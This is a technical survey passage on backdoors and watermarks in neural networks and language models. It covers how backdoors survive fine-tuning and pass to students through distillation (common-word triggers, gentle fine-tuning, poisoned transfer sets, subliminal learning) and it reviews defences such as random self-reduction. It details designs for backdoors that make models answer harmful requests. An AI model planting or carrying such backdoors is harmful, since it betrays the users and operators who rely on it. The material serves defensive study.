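P-Trojan is best compared with the easy-to-learn trigger, because both began at 100% success. The easy-to-learn trigger fell to 4% in the largest model while P-Trojan survived. This suggests that alignment made a difference, although backdoors with equal success rates can differ in strength. BadEdit kept its more modest success without any attempt at alignment, so alignment isn't the only way for a backdoor to persist.

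Cui and colleagues also found that methods meant to prevent forgetting preserve the backdoor. Developers use these methods to keep a model from losing old skills while it learns new ones. One method, replay, mixes examples of the old task into the new training data, and another freezes part of the model. In the table, the 100% figures after training on new tasks come from runs with replay. The next table compares the methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

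| Training on new tasks | Attack success | Accuracy on the original task | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67% | 81% | 46% |
| With replay | 100% | 88% | 46% |
| With part of the model frozen | 100% | 95% | 10% |

The backdoor and the wanted ability faded together under ordinary fine-tuning, and replay preserved both. We would expect this if the two were entangled, but it isn't enough to show that they are. All three treatments used clean training, which P-Trojan is designed to survive. Cui and colleagues didn't test a treatment that searches for the trigger's effects and trains against them.

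A detector that examines the model's internal values caught 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary ones. Triggered prompts therefore still affected those values differently, and a more selective treatment might be able to use that difference.

The attack also made the model worse at mathematics in one setting. After both rounds of fine-tuning with replay, the largest backdoored model solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a model that never had a backdoor. When the researchers reversed the order of the rounds, the backdoored model solved 58% and the attack still succeeded 98% of the time, so the backdoor doesn't always cause this loss.

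### What the theory of alignment covers

Cui and colleagues support their design with a bound on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning:

L_b(after) ≤ L_b(before) + (β/2)Δ² − υGΔ × similarity.

Here Δ limits how far the weights move, and β, υ and G are constants. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Doubling Δ doubles the last term, which protects the backdoor, but quadruples the term before it, which allows for damage. The bound therefore guarantees persistence only for small updates. The proof also assumes that the weights move along the gradient of the attacker's chosen task, but training on programming problems may not move them that way.

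Another gap in the proof is that it measures gradient similarity at the model's last layer but treats the result as if it applied to all the weights. Two gradients can agree at the last layer and conflict over the weights as a whole, because a change in the weights affects some of the last layer's values more than others. The measurements also suggest this problem. The fixed trigger had a positive similarity of 0.20, but clean training on the same task cut its attack success from 100% to 70%. P-Trojan had a similarity of 0.60 and stayed at 100%. The support for P-Trojan therefore comes from the experiments, which all used small models.

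### A watermark with a proof

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about how removing a watermark affects the model's quality. The watermark has no trigger. It adds a small random number to the bias of each token in the vocabulary, which makes the model use some tokens slightly more often and others slightly less. The owner keeps the list of random numbers, Δ, and uses it to recognise the model's weights or the text it writes.

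The proof describes a game. The owner takes original weights *w*, adds Δ and gives the result to an adversary, who returns changed weights *z*. The adversary wins if the owner can't detect the watermark in *z* and *z* is still close enough to *w*. If the vocabulary has *n* tokens and ε is the typical size of the random numbers, the distances are roughly

planting: ε√n;  removal: at least εn/√(log n).

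With 50,000 tokens, and ignoring constant factors, removing the backdoor takes a change about 57 times as large as planting it did, because the adversary has to move against Δ without knowing its direction. In a space with *n* dimensions, only about 1/√n of a move in a random direction goes along any particular direction.

The theorem assumes that the adversary knows nothing about the direction of Δ, but someone who has the original model can subtract it from the watermarked one to find Δ. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) also points out that the watermark favours the same tokens in every context, which makes it similar to earlier watermarks that researchers have reverse-engineered.

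The theorem also defines quality as closeness to the original weights, which is a poor measure of ability. For example, adding the same number to every bias counts as a loss of quality even though it changes none of the model's outputs. A second theorem covers detection from text alone, but only if the adversary changes just the last layer's biases and the text is varied enough.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that the watermark is entangled with anything useful. In the game, the original model counts as ideal, so an adversary who knew Δ could remove the watermark and improve the model. The right change is hard to find without Δ, but this protects the watermark only while Δ stays secret. Christ and colleagues also cite a proof that a sufficiently strong adversary can remove any watermark from a language model.

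In the experiments, random noise was added to the biases to try to erase the watermark. Under the strongest attack, detection fell to 50% only when text quality, as scored by another language model, had dropped from about 60 out of 100 to zero. But that much noise would also ruin an unmarked model, so the result mostly measures the damage done by the noise.

Ordinary changes to a model are a more realistic test. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned a model carrying this watermark to follow instructions. Using a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text, they detected the watermark in 97% of news-style passages but only 71% of answers to instructions. Further training on web text weakened it and the three other watermarks they tested. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) proposes testing such watermarks under fine-tuning, pruning, merging and quantization, which stores weights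 with fewer digits. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) finds merging surprisingly damaging. Merging combines several models' weights to join their strengths, so a watermark that it weakens is not firmly tied to those strengths.

### Does removal have to reduce accuracy?

A treated model can lose accuracy because the treatment is crude or because the backdoor was holding up something useful. Treating a similar clean model as well, as TrojAI did, separates the two:

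cost of losing the backdoor = loss in the backdoored model − loss in the clean model.

If the backdoored model loses 8 points and the clean one loses 6, at most 2 points are evidence of entanglement.

*Neural Dehydration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) comes close to this test. They applied the same treatments to CIFAR-10 classifiers with ten different watermarks, including the entangled one. Their own method uses the model's weights to generate images that the model confidently assigns to each category. Because the watermark is stored in the weights, some of these images contain traces of it. The method sorts the images by the units they activate and trains the model to give different answers to the suspicious ones. Using it doesn't require knowing the trigger or the kind of watermark.

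The table shows their results for the entangled watermark. The watermark score is 100 when the watermark always works. A score below 50 means the owner can no longer distinguish the model from one that never had the watermark.

| Treatment | Clean accuracy | Watermark score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 100 |
| Fine-tuning | 86.9% | 81.2 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 88.9% | 70.2 |
| Neural Dehydration, 1,000 labelled images | 93.3% | 47.6 |
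| Neural Dehydration, no images | 90.7% | 48.2 |

Fine-tuning lowered the classifier's accuracy by 7.1 points but left the entangled watermark in place, so the loss can't have come from removing it. Someone who tried only fine-tuning could still mistake that loss for evidence that the watermark was tied to the classifier's abilities. The same fine-tuning lowered accuracy by between 8 and 9 points with three watermarks that nobody had tried to entangle. Neural Dehydration removed the entangled watermark with a loss of 0.7 points, tied for the smallest among the ten watermarks. The largest loss from removal was 7.9 points, for a watermark made of unrelated abstract pictures.

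These results refute the strong claim for this watermark, at least in the version Lu and colleagues built. Their version worked every time before treatment, unlike the original on the same photographs, so the two may not have been equally entangled. Other work also counts against the claim. *SoK* (2021), a study of watermarks in image classifiers, reports combined attacks that removed every watermark it surveyed. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) cites a finding that many watermark-free models have weights close to those of the marked one. There appears to be no comparable test of P-Trojan.

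### Restoring lost ability with clean data

If Snoogle could have trained an equally accurate classifier honestly, then some set of weights has all the abilities the bank wants and no backdoor. With enough clean data, the bank could in principle reach such weights, no matter which abilities the treatment destroyed along the way. Whether this is practical depends on how much data it takes.

Neural Dehydration removed the entangled image watermark with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell by 3.3 points without any images and by 0.7 points with 1,000 labelled images. The two runs used different learning rates, so the images may not account for the whole difference.

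Repair can be much harder in a language model. Bakshi and colleagues replaced the last layer of a watermarked model with random numbers and retrained only that layer. The model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between, was 15 before the reset. It was about 78,500 after retraining on 80 million tokens of text, and still 352 after 800 million. A reset would presumably do similar damage to an unmarked model, so this result is little evidence that the watermark is entangled with the model's abilities. But it shows that removing a backdoor can do more damage than a buyer can accept, even when the backdoor isn't tied to any ability the buyer wants to keep.

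The buyer's data also has to cover the abilities that the treatment damaged. A bank may have enough loan records to repair a loan classifier, but few users of a language model have data for everything it can do.

P-Trojan makes repair harder because training on clean data for the attacker's chosen task can preserve the backdoor along with the ability. A defender would have to train against the suspected backdoor while repairing the model, as Neural Dehydration does, instead of relying on clean examples alone.

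## When does a backdoor pass from teacher to student?

A student copies the teacher's outputs on the transfer set, so the teacher's backdoor can reach the student only by changing those outputs. Suppose a backdoored teacher and a clean one give identical outputs on the whole transfer set. If the bank trains a student from each, with the same starting weights and random numbers, every training step is the same, so the two students end up identical.

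The signature backdoor meets this condition because none of the bank's records has a valid signature, so the bank gets exactly the student it would have gotten from a clean teacher. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* suggests that owners limit queries or require users to authenticate, to stop people from removing its signature-based watermark by distillation. Snoogle could impose the same restrictions and claim to be protecting its intellectual property.

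The argument fails if the bank takes more than outputs from Snoogle. A student built with Snoogle's altered architecture or the Fourier backdoor's rigged random numbers has the backdoor before training starts.

Backdoors learned from data are less predictable, because planting one can slightly change the teacher's outputs even on ordinary inputs. Whether the student picks up the backdoor depends on how strongly these changes appear on the transfer set and how much of the teacher's output the student is trained on.

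### Labels and probabilities

The bank can record only the teacher's answer, or it can record the probability the teacher gives to every possible answer. A common training loss for image classifiers combines the teacher's probabilities with correct labels:

loss = (1 − α) × error on the labels + α × τ² × mismatch with the teacher's probabilities.

The weight α sets how much the student relies on the teacher. The temperature τ softens the probabilities. If the teacher gives answer *i* the score zᵢ (researchers call these scores logits), the softened probability is

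pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/τ) / (e^(z₁/τ) + e^(z₂/τ) + …).

Suppose a teacher looks at a picture of a cat and gives "cat" a score of 10, "dog" 4 and "truck" 3. At τ = 1, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.2% and 0.1%. At τ = 5, they are 65%, 19% and 16%. Now suppose a backdoor that favours "dog" also raises its score on ordinary pictures, from 4 to 4.5. The probability of "dog" rises by 0.16 percentage points at τ = 1 and by 1.6 points at τ = 5. The teacher's answer is "cat" throughout, so a student that saw only answers would learn nothing from the change. (The scores are invented.)

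With language models, the equivalent choice is whether to train the student on text the teacher wrote or on the teacher's probabilities for each token.

### Rare triggers

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six published backdoors in versions of Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Each backdoor made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They distilled each backdoored teacher into a clean Llama 2, using the teacher's probabilities on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions.

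The students answered between 0.7% and 5.7% of 300 harmful requests with the trigger and between 1.3% and 4.3% without it, and the trigger never added more than 3 percentage points. Five of the six teachers had weak backdoors, with attack success between 10% and 37%, so they had little to pass on. The sixth is better evidence, because attack success fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student.

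De Muri and colleagues attribute this to rare triggers. Attackers usually choose words that users are unlikely to type by accident, and those words rarely appear in a transfer set either.

A backdoor with a rare trigger can still pass to the student. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. When the trigger was a rare made-up word, students that learned from the teachers' probabilities on 3,000 ordinary questions refused 11% to 42% of requests with the trigger and 3% or 4% of requests without it. Refusing may be easier to pass on than answering harmful requests, because these models' safety training works against answering them. The teachers in this study also responded to their triggers more reliably than most of De Muri's, with attack success of at least 98.5%.

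The teachers in Mansurov and colleagues' study had learned one fixed refusal sentence, and the researchers at first counted only student answers that contained it. Every student scored 0% by this measure, which missed refusals phrased in other words. A language model used as a judge identified those refusals, and its labels matched human labels in 98% of 50 sampled cases.

In the same study, transfer depended heavily on what the student was trained on. Across four triggers and two transfer sets, students trained on the teachers' written answers refused 1.72% of triggered requests on average, slightly less than the 2.19% they refused before distillation. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused 20.47%.

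### Triggers made of common words

De Muri and colleagues designed a backdoor for distillation whose trigger combines several words that are each common in the transfer set but rarely occur together. To see why this helps, suppose a trigger has three parts, and each part adds 4 to the log-odds of the attacker's response.

| Parts in the prompt | Log-odds | Probability of the attacker's response |
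|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9 | 0.01% |
| 1 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% |

Thousands of prompts in the transfer set contain one part of the trigger. A student that sees the teacher's probabilities on these prompts can learn that each part adds 4. The three additions together give it the whole backdoor, even if it never sees a prompt with all three parts. A student trained on written answers would have much less to learn from, because it would see the attacker's response to only about one in 150 of these prompts.

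De Muri and colleagues tested such triggers with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, both from the Llama 3 family. One backdoor made the teacher answer harmful requests, and another made it answer in French. The table gives the share of the students' answers that showed the behaviour the attacker wanted, when the attacker had chosen the trigger words with Alpaca in mind.

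| Transfer set | Harmful answers, no trigger | Harmful answers, trigger | French, no trigger | French, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.9% | 23.9% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| Chatbot conversations | 2.2% | 7.8% | 3.5% | 13.4% |
| Programming | 2.3% | 8.9% | 1.9% | 50.2% |
| Mathematics | 15.8% | 24.0% | 0.2% | 10.6% |

The results for French are easier to interpret than those for harmful requests, because students of a clean teacher never answered in French. They did answer some harmful requests without any trigger, about 10% in most cases and 20% after distillation on mathematics, so the 7.8% and 8.9% in the table are weak evidence of a working attack. Attack success on the chatbot conversations was much higher, reaching 59.9%, when the attacker prepared for three collections of text instead of one.

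To check the mechanism, the researchers removed every Alpaca example that contained any part of the trigger, then restored the examples in stages. The backdoor passed to the student more strongly as they restored more examples, and most of the effect came from examples with exactly one part of the trigger.

The design has drawbacks for the attacker. Each word of one three-word trigger chosen for Alpaca appeared in roughly 3,800 to 5,400 instructions, and all three appeared together in 128. A backdoor that switched to French on those 128 would leave visible evidence in the bank's transfer set. Teachers with the harmful backdoor also scored between 45% and 47% on a test of truthfulness, compared with 55% for the original model. The French backdoor caused no such loss.

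Transfer between model families was mixed. When De Muri and colleagues distilled a backdoored Llama 2 into Mistral, a model from another company, the student answered in French 68.6% of the time with the trigger and 3.3% without it. With the harmful backdoor, the figures were 20.7% with the trigger and 21.1% without it. The student had become less safe in general, and the trigger made no difference. The 20.7% figure alone would have looked like a successful transfer.

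Mansurov and colleagues also tried a trigger made of common words. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities on ordinary questions refused between 19% and 85.5% of triggered requests, while students trained on written answers refused 3% or less. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so the exact rates are uncertain.

### Gentle fine-tuning

The design by De Muri and colleagues depends on guessing what text the defender will use. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) used a simpler method to make backdoors in image classifiers survive distillation. They trained a clean classifier, then fine-tuned it very gently on a mixture of ordinary and triggered images. The trigger was a faint pattern that barely affects a clean model. They call a trigger weak if adding it to images raises a clean model's rate of giving the attacker's answer by at most about 10 percentage points.

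On CIFAR-10, the backdoor passed reliably to the student only when the teacher's fine-tuning was gentle. The backdoor worked almost every time in the teacher, whether the fine-tuning was fast or gentle. After distillation, it worked in 3.6% of cases if the fine-tuning had been fast and 97.4% if it had been gentle. Gentle fine-tuning lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 3.5 points, while fast fine-tuning did not lower it.

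Wang and Zhao suppose that fast fine-tuning gives the teacher a separate response to the trigger and does not change its outputs on ordinary images. Gentle fine-tuning would instead adjust features that the teacher uses for every image, so that its probabilities on ordinary images shift slightly towards the attacker's answer. They infer this from the students' behaviour. Attack success in the student was 21% at temperature τ = 1 and 96% at τ = 3, which fits the explanation because a higher temperature makes small differences between unlikely answers show up more.

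The students had different architectures from the teacher and trained on a separate half of the images, so the attack did not require shared weights or shared data. On a harder task with 50 ImageNet categories, the attack succeeded 70% to 81% of the time in students trained on the teacher's probabilities.

A backdoor carried by such slight changes is also easy to disturb. When Wang and Zhao repaired the teacher with attention distillation before copying it, attack success in the student dropped to about 3%, and the student's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 85.7%.

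### Triggers that fool any model

Wang and Zhao chose a weak trigger because they doubted earlier results. In ADBA, an attack that Ge and colleagues published in 2021, the attacker trains a stand-in student alongside the teacher and adjusts the trigger until it works on both. Wang and Zhao object that this process can produce a universal adversarial perturbation, a pattern that makes classifiers in general misread most images even without a backdoor. The student would respond to such a trigger whoever the teacher was, so a high attack success rate would not be evidence that a backdoor had passed between them.

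A student of a clean teacher provides the control. It should have the same architecture, transfer set and training as the student under test, and the researchers should give both the same triggered inputs. They should also measure how often each student gives the attacker's answer without the trigger, because a badly damaged model may give that answer to almost everything. For each student, the effect of the trigger is

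gain = rate of the attacker's answer with the trigger − rate without it.

The part of the gain due to the backdoor is the gain in the backdoored teacher's student minus the gain in the clean teacher's student. The table gives these figures, in percentage points, for one student architecture trained on the teacher's probabilities.

| Attack | Images | Gain, clean teacher | Gain, backdoored teacher | Difference |
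|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA | CIFAR-10 | 86.4 | 70.8 | −15.6 |
| ADBA | ImageNet, 50 categories | 0.0 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| BackWeak | CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| BackWeak | ImageNet, 50 categories | 1.9 | 78.5 | 76.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the ADBA trigger worked better on the student of a clean teacher than on the student of the backdoored one, so the backdoor had contributed nothing. On the ImageNet categories, ADBA had an attack success rate of 62% in the student, but the trigger accounted for only 18 points of that. The attack also damaged the teacher, which reduced the student's accuracy to 52%, compared with 76% for a student of a clean teacher.

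BackWeak passes the same test by a wide margin. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ADBA. Its code was not public, so Wang and Zhao had to write their own version, and they also limited the strength of its trigger.

The objection matters even more for distillation-conditional backdoors, which are dormant in the teacher and active in the student. A bank could run every trigger test on the teacher and find nothing. Chen and colleagues proposed such an attack, called SCAR, in 2025. Wang and Zhao suggest a simple explanation for its success, in which the attacker finds a pattern that fools clean models and then trains the teacher to resist it. The student copies the teacher only on clean images, so it never learns this resistance, and the pattern fools it as it would a clean model.

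They tested this explanation on CIFAR-10 with a simplified version of SCAR that leaves out the stand-in student the full attack uses while training the teacher. The first column shows the most the trigger could change any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Largest pixel change | Gain in a clean teacher | Attack success in the resistant teacher | Attack success in its student |
|---|---|---|---|
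| 8 | 14.4 points | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 69.7 points | 1.4% | 32.5% |
| 24 | 88.0 points | 1.5% | 61.2% |
| 32 | 89.8 points | 1.5% | 87.1% |

The attack worked on most images only when the trigger already fooled a clean teacher nearly every time. With BackWeak's weak trigger, the attack success rate in the student was about 2%. Wang and Zhao also point out that SCAR failed in its designers' own tests when they used a plain patch as the trigger. These results are strong evidence that known distillation-conditional backdoors rely on patterns that fool any model, but they are not conclusive, because the full attack might add something that the simplified one lacks.

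The difference matters to the bank but not to Snoogle's customers, whose loans would go through either way. A trigger that fools any model would still work if the bank replaced Snoogle with an honest supplier, and outsiders could look for one without buying anything from Snoogle. Cleaning the teacher wouldn't help, so the bank would need a defence against adversarial examples, such as smoothing.

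### A poisoned transfer set

A clean teacher can also produce a backdoored student if an attacker can tamper with the transfer set. Suppose the bank trusts its teacher but lets the loan broker supply some of the applications. The broker could add his trigger to some bad applications and label them as approved. A clean teacher would still reject them, so training the student on its outputs counteracts the false labels.

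*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on CIFAR-10. Ordinary false labels gave an attack success rate close to 100% when the student learned from labels alone, and almost zero when it learned from the teacher alone.

Their own attack uses the teacher's mistakes to plant a backdoor in the student. The attacker slightly alters a picture of a deer until the clean teacher classifies it as a frog, though people still see a deer. The attacker then adds a small white patch and keeps the picture only if the teacher still classifies it as a frog. During distillation, the label and the teacher's probabilities both link the patch to frogs. The test adds only the patch to ordinary pictures of deer, to check that the student has learned to respond to the patch itself.

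With the best methods of altering the pictures, students classified 99% or 100% of these deer as frogs, whether or not they used the labels. Students trained on a clean transfer set did so for 3% or 4%. Less suitable methods gave much weaker backdoors, and in one case students classified only 6% to 13% of the deer as frogs. Ma and colleagues suggest that with some methods the student learns to recognise the alterations, which are missing from the test pictures.

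These figures come from poisoning about as many pictures as the whole deer category contains. When the attacker altered only a tenth of the deer pictures, or about 1% of the transfer set, the attack still succeeded about 75% of the time. Shrinking the student to about a quarter of its original size made no difference.

In a test on ten ImageNet categories, Ma and colleagues used artificial pictures partway between a chihuahua and an Egyptian cat. Attack success reached 98% when the teacher and student had different architectures. But a student trained on a clean transfer set also classified 39% of the patched chihuahuas as Egyptian cats, so the poisoning accounts for at most 59 percentage points. In the other two pairs of architectures, students trained on clean sets made this error 7% and 29% of the time.

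The attacker has to know how the teacher will classify each altered input, so the bank could make this attack harder by keeping its teacher private.

### Unrelated data and a shared starting point

Each backdoor so far has reached the student through inputs that resemble the ones it acts on, but subliminal learning does not need this resemblance. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a language model told to prefer owls could pass that preference to a student through lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes subliminal learning as the transfer of a behaviour or bias between two initially identical models, and notes that people cannot see the relevant patterns in the data.

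A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights θ, and planting the backdoor changes the teacher's weights by δ. For a small change, the teacher's output on any input moves by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how much each output depends on each weight. If the student takes a small step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by

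Δ = η JᵀJδ,  so  Δ · δ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the change that planted the backdoor, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from unrelated weights, its J is a different matrix and the result no longer holds. The calculation covers only small changes, and δ contains everything the teacher learned, so a student that moves partly along δ may not get a working backdoor. A signature circuit doesn't change any output on unsigned inputs, so this process can't pass it on through them.

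In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor could pass this way. They trained a teacher with 9 billion parameters to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, which it did 95.5% of the time. The students started from the same base model and learned from about 90,000 number sequences that contained no names or French. Three students trained on the teacher's probabilities answered in French to an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names, and to none with male names or no name. They also answered in French to 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had never seen in training.

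The size of the effect is unreliable. The rates in the three students ranged from 15% to 39%, and the researchers had kept the half of the sequences most characteristic of the backdoored teacher, which a bank would have no reason to do.

Training on the sequences alone, without probabilities, took 50 times as much data. In a run with 4.5 million sequences, French first appeared after about 3.4 million, and the rate peaked at 17% and ended at 8.5%. In the study by Mansurov and colleagues, written answers failed to pass on the backdoor, but the students saw only 3,000 examples. That failure is now less reassuring, because a faint backdoor might still pass with several million.

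Dubiński and colleagues used an ordinary skill, counting letters, to test how much it matters that the student and teacher share a base. A student with the same base as its teacher improved from 27% to as much as 60% after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, almost the same as the 9.3% for a control trained on a clean teacher's answers.

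The control is necessary for traits like these too, because training on any text can change a test score. Mansurov and colleagues found that one small model improved by 3.5 points on a science test after training on number sequences from a teacher that had trained on similar questions. Sequences from a clean teacher raised its score by 2.0 points, so more than half of the gain did not come from the teacher's training on those questions.

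### What the bank can change

The bank controls the student's starting weights and should get them from someone other than Snoogle. Starting weights unrelated to the teacher's appear to block subliminal learning. They don't block triggers made of common words, which passed from Llama 2 to Mistral, or BackWeak, which passed between different architectures.

The bank can also give the student less information by training it on written answers instead of probabilities. This stopped nearly all the backdoors that Mansurov and colleagues tested. It made little difference to scores in one of their comparisons, where students of teachers specially trained for a science test averaged 31.1% with either method.

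In image classification, the student can rely more on correct labels and less on the teacher. When Wang and Zhao reduced the teacher's weight α from 0.5 to 0.1, attack success fell from 97% to 19%, and accuracy rose slightly. This works only if the labels are trustworthy. If a broker falsifies them, the bank should rely on the teacher alone. The bank therefore has to decide whether it trusts its teacher or its data more. Neither setting stops the altered pictures that Ma and colleagues used.

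Choosing the transfer set is harder. Using records from the bank's own files keeps the broker from influencing the set, but a backdoored teacher can still favour the attacker's answer on ordinary inputs. An unusual transfer set makes it harder for an attacker to choose in advance words that will appear in it, though common English words appear in almost any set. The French backdoor that De Muri and colleagues prepared for everyday instructions still worked half the time after distillation on programming examples.

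Ma and colleagues suggest two filters for cases where outsiders supply some of the data. One rejects inputs whose classification changes after a slight alteration, and the other looks for groups of similar images that the teacher repeatedly assigns to an unrelated category. They did not test either filter. Nobody appears to have published a test that combines an unrelated student, written answers and private transfer data against a backdoor designed to survive distillation.

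## Which removal methods keep a guarantee against these constructions?

Retraining, smoothing and distillation change Snoogle's model or its inputs in the hope of weakening the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by Goldwasser and colleagues, describes a method in which the bank runs the model on random applications rather than the customer's own, then works out the customer's answer from the outputs. Computer scientists developed this technique, called random self-reduction, in the 1980s to correct faulty programs. It has a proven guarantee only for tasks whose correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern.

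### Correcting a faulty adder

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a program *P* that adds and subtracts modulo *n*, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*. It gives wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, a second program *C* picks a random number *u* and computes

C(x, +, y) = P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

The *u* added to *x* cancels the *u* subtracted from *y*. Suppose *n* is 1,000 and *C* has to add 370 and 580. If *u* is 810, the first call gives 370 + 810 = 1,180, which is 180 modulo 1,000. The second gives 580 − 810 = −230, which is 770 modulo 1,000. The third adds 180 and 770 to get 950, the right answer.

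Each attempt makes three calls, and each call has a 15% chance of being wrong. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most 15% + 15% + 15% = 45%. A single attempt can therefore be less reliable than calling *P* once, but it is right at least 55% of the time, and *C* can repeat it with a new *u* and take the majority answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of *s* attempts is wrong with probability at most

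e^(−2 × s × 0.05²),

where 0.05 is the gap between 55% and one half. For 1,000 attempts, or 3,000 calls, this is about 0.7%. The calculation fails if the random errors happen to bunch around this particular *x* and *y*, which becomes extremely unlikely as *n* grows.

*C* never tries to find out where *P* is wrong. If *P* had no errors, *C* would give the same answers.

### Queries that look like random draws

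The example works only if the errors are random. Suppose instead that Snoogle wrote *P* and corrupted every addition whose first number is 370. That is only one addition in 1,000, but *C* would always fail to add 370 and 580, because its first call always includes 370.

To defeat a malicious supplier, every query has to look, on its own, like a random draw from the data. Take a function with one input, such as f(x) = 3x modulo 1,000. For any *u*,

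f(x) = f(u) + f(x − u).

If *u* is random, it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, and so is x − u. If Snoogle's version of *f* is wrong on one input in 1,000, an attempt fails with probability at most 2 in 1,000, whichever inputs Snoogle corrupted and whichever *x* the customer brings. The union bound gives this limit even though the two queries depend on each other.

The bank's tests measure how often the model errs on random draws, so the model has the same error rate on queries drawn the same way. The tests don't establish the error rate on queries close to a customer's application, so Snoogle can defeat smoothing by corrupting the model's answers to all of them.

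Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, explain how the method extends to polynomials. The defender draws a line through *x* in a random direction *b* and queries the model at x + b, x + 2b and so on. Along the line, the polynomial has a single variable, so a few points determine it. For a polynomial of degree 2, three points are enough:

f(x) = 3f(x + b) − 3f(x + 2b) + f(x + 3b).

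With f(x) = x², x = 5 and b = 2, this gives 3 × 49 − 3 × 81 + 121 = 25, which is 5². If b is chosen at random and all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, each of the three points is a uniformly random input. A model that is wrong on at most one input in nine is then correct on all three points at least two thirds of the time. Repeating this with new random values of b and taking the majority answer makes an error unlikely.

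### Defining a secure repair

The bank generally doesn't know what a clean version of Snoogle's model would look like. Many different models are accurate enough to pass the bank's tests, and Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor broadly, as any procedure used to pick one of them with bad intent. A secure treatment takes this choice away from Snoogle.

Let *f* be the supplied model and G(f) the distribution of models that the treatment produces from it. (It is a distribution because the treatment uses random numbers.) Let G* be a distribution of clean models that depends on the bank's population of customers but not on *f*. The treatment is secure if, for every *f* with an error of at most ε₀,

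distance(G(f), G*) ≤ negl(s),

and the new model's error is at most ε₁, except with negligible probability. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, and *s* is the security level. A backdoored *f* and an honest one both lead to nearly the same G*, so the bank ends up with essentially the same model either way.

The definition requires only that Snoogle's model be accurate, which the bank can test on records it trusts. How Snoogle hid the backdoor doesn't matter, nor does whether any test could detect it. The definition covers the signature backdoor, the Fourier backdoor and a corrupted neighbourhood, as long as the model is accurate enough. The bank must also assume that the correct answers follow the required pattern, which it can't always check.

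The new model can still be wrong about a particular customer, but Snoogle can't choose which one. Like any treatment, the method is worthwhile only if it takes far fewer resources than training from scratch.

### A whole clean model

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish global mitigation, which produces a complete new model, from local mitigation, which produces one answer for one input. Their global method applies to yes-or-no questions whose answers come from a "Fourier-heavy" function.

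Write each field of an application as +1 for yes or −1 for no. Any function of these fields is a weighted sum of products of them. For instance, a rule that approves customers only if they have a job (x₁) and no past defaults (x₂) is

f(x) = ½(−1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂).

A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight in this sum is at least τ in size. Here τ can be ½. A smaller τ allows more complicated rules.

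The treatment first queries Snoogle's model and uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to list the products with large weights. It then discards Snoogle's weights and estimates new ones from trusted records, so Snoogle can influence the result only through the list.

The proof shows that the list is the same for every sufficiently accurate model. If the squared errors of Snoogle's model and the best τ-heavy function are at most (τ/6)², each weight differs between them by at most τ/3. A weight that is zero in the best function is then at most τ/3 in Snoogle's model, and one that is τ or more is at least 2τ/3, so a cutoff between τ/3 and 2τ/3 separates the two kinds.

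For models that output only yes or no, the error rate must be at most (τ/12)². With the two-condition rule, the limit is one application in 576, and confirming such a low rate would take well over a thousand trusted records. With 16 fields and rules that combine up to four of them, τ is ⅛ and the limit is one in 9,216. Allowing much more error would let Snoogle delete an entire product from the sum, which would leave the list incomplete. The guaranteed error of the repaired model is slightly more than four times the limit for the original.

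The treatment takes polynomial time because it can query Snoogle's model on inputs of its choice. Rules that depend on about log *n* of the *n* fields can also be learned from random records alone, but the known general method takes time that grows like *n* to the power log *n*, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists.

### One answer at a time

The local methods cover scores that are close to a linear or polynomial function of ordinary decimal numbers. Modular arithmetic doesn't help here. If *u* is a random application, x − u might have a negative income, and Snoogle's accuracy on real applications doesn't guarantee accuracy on x − u.

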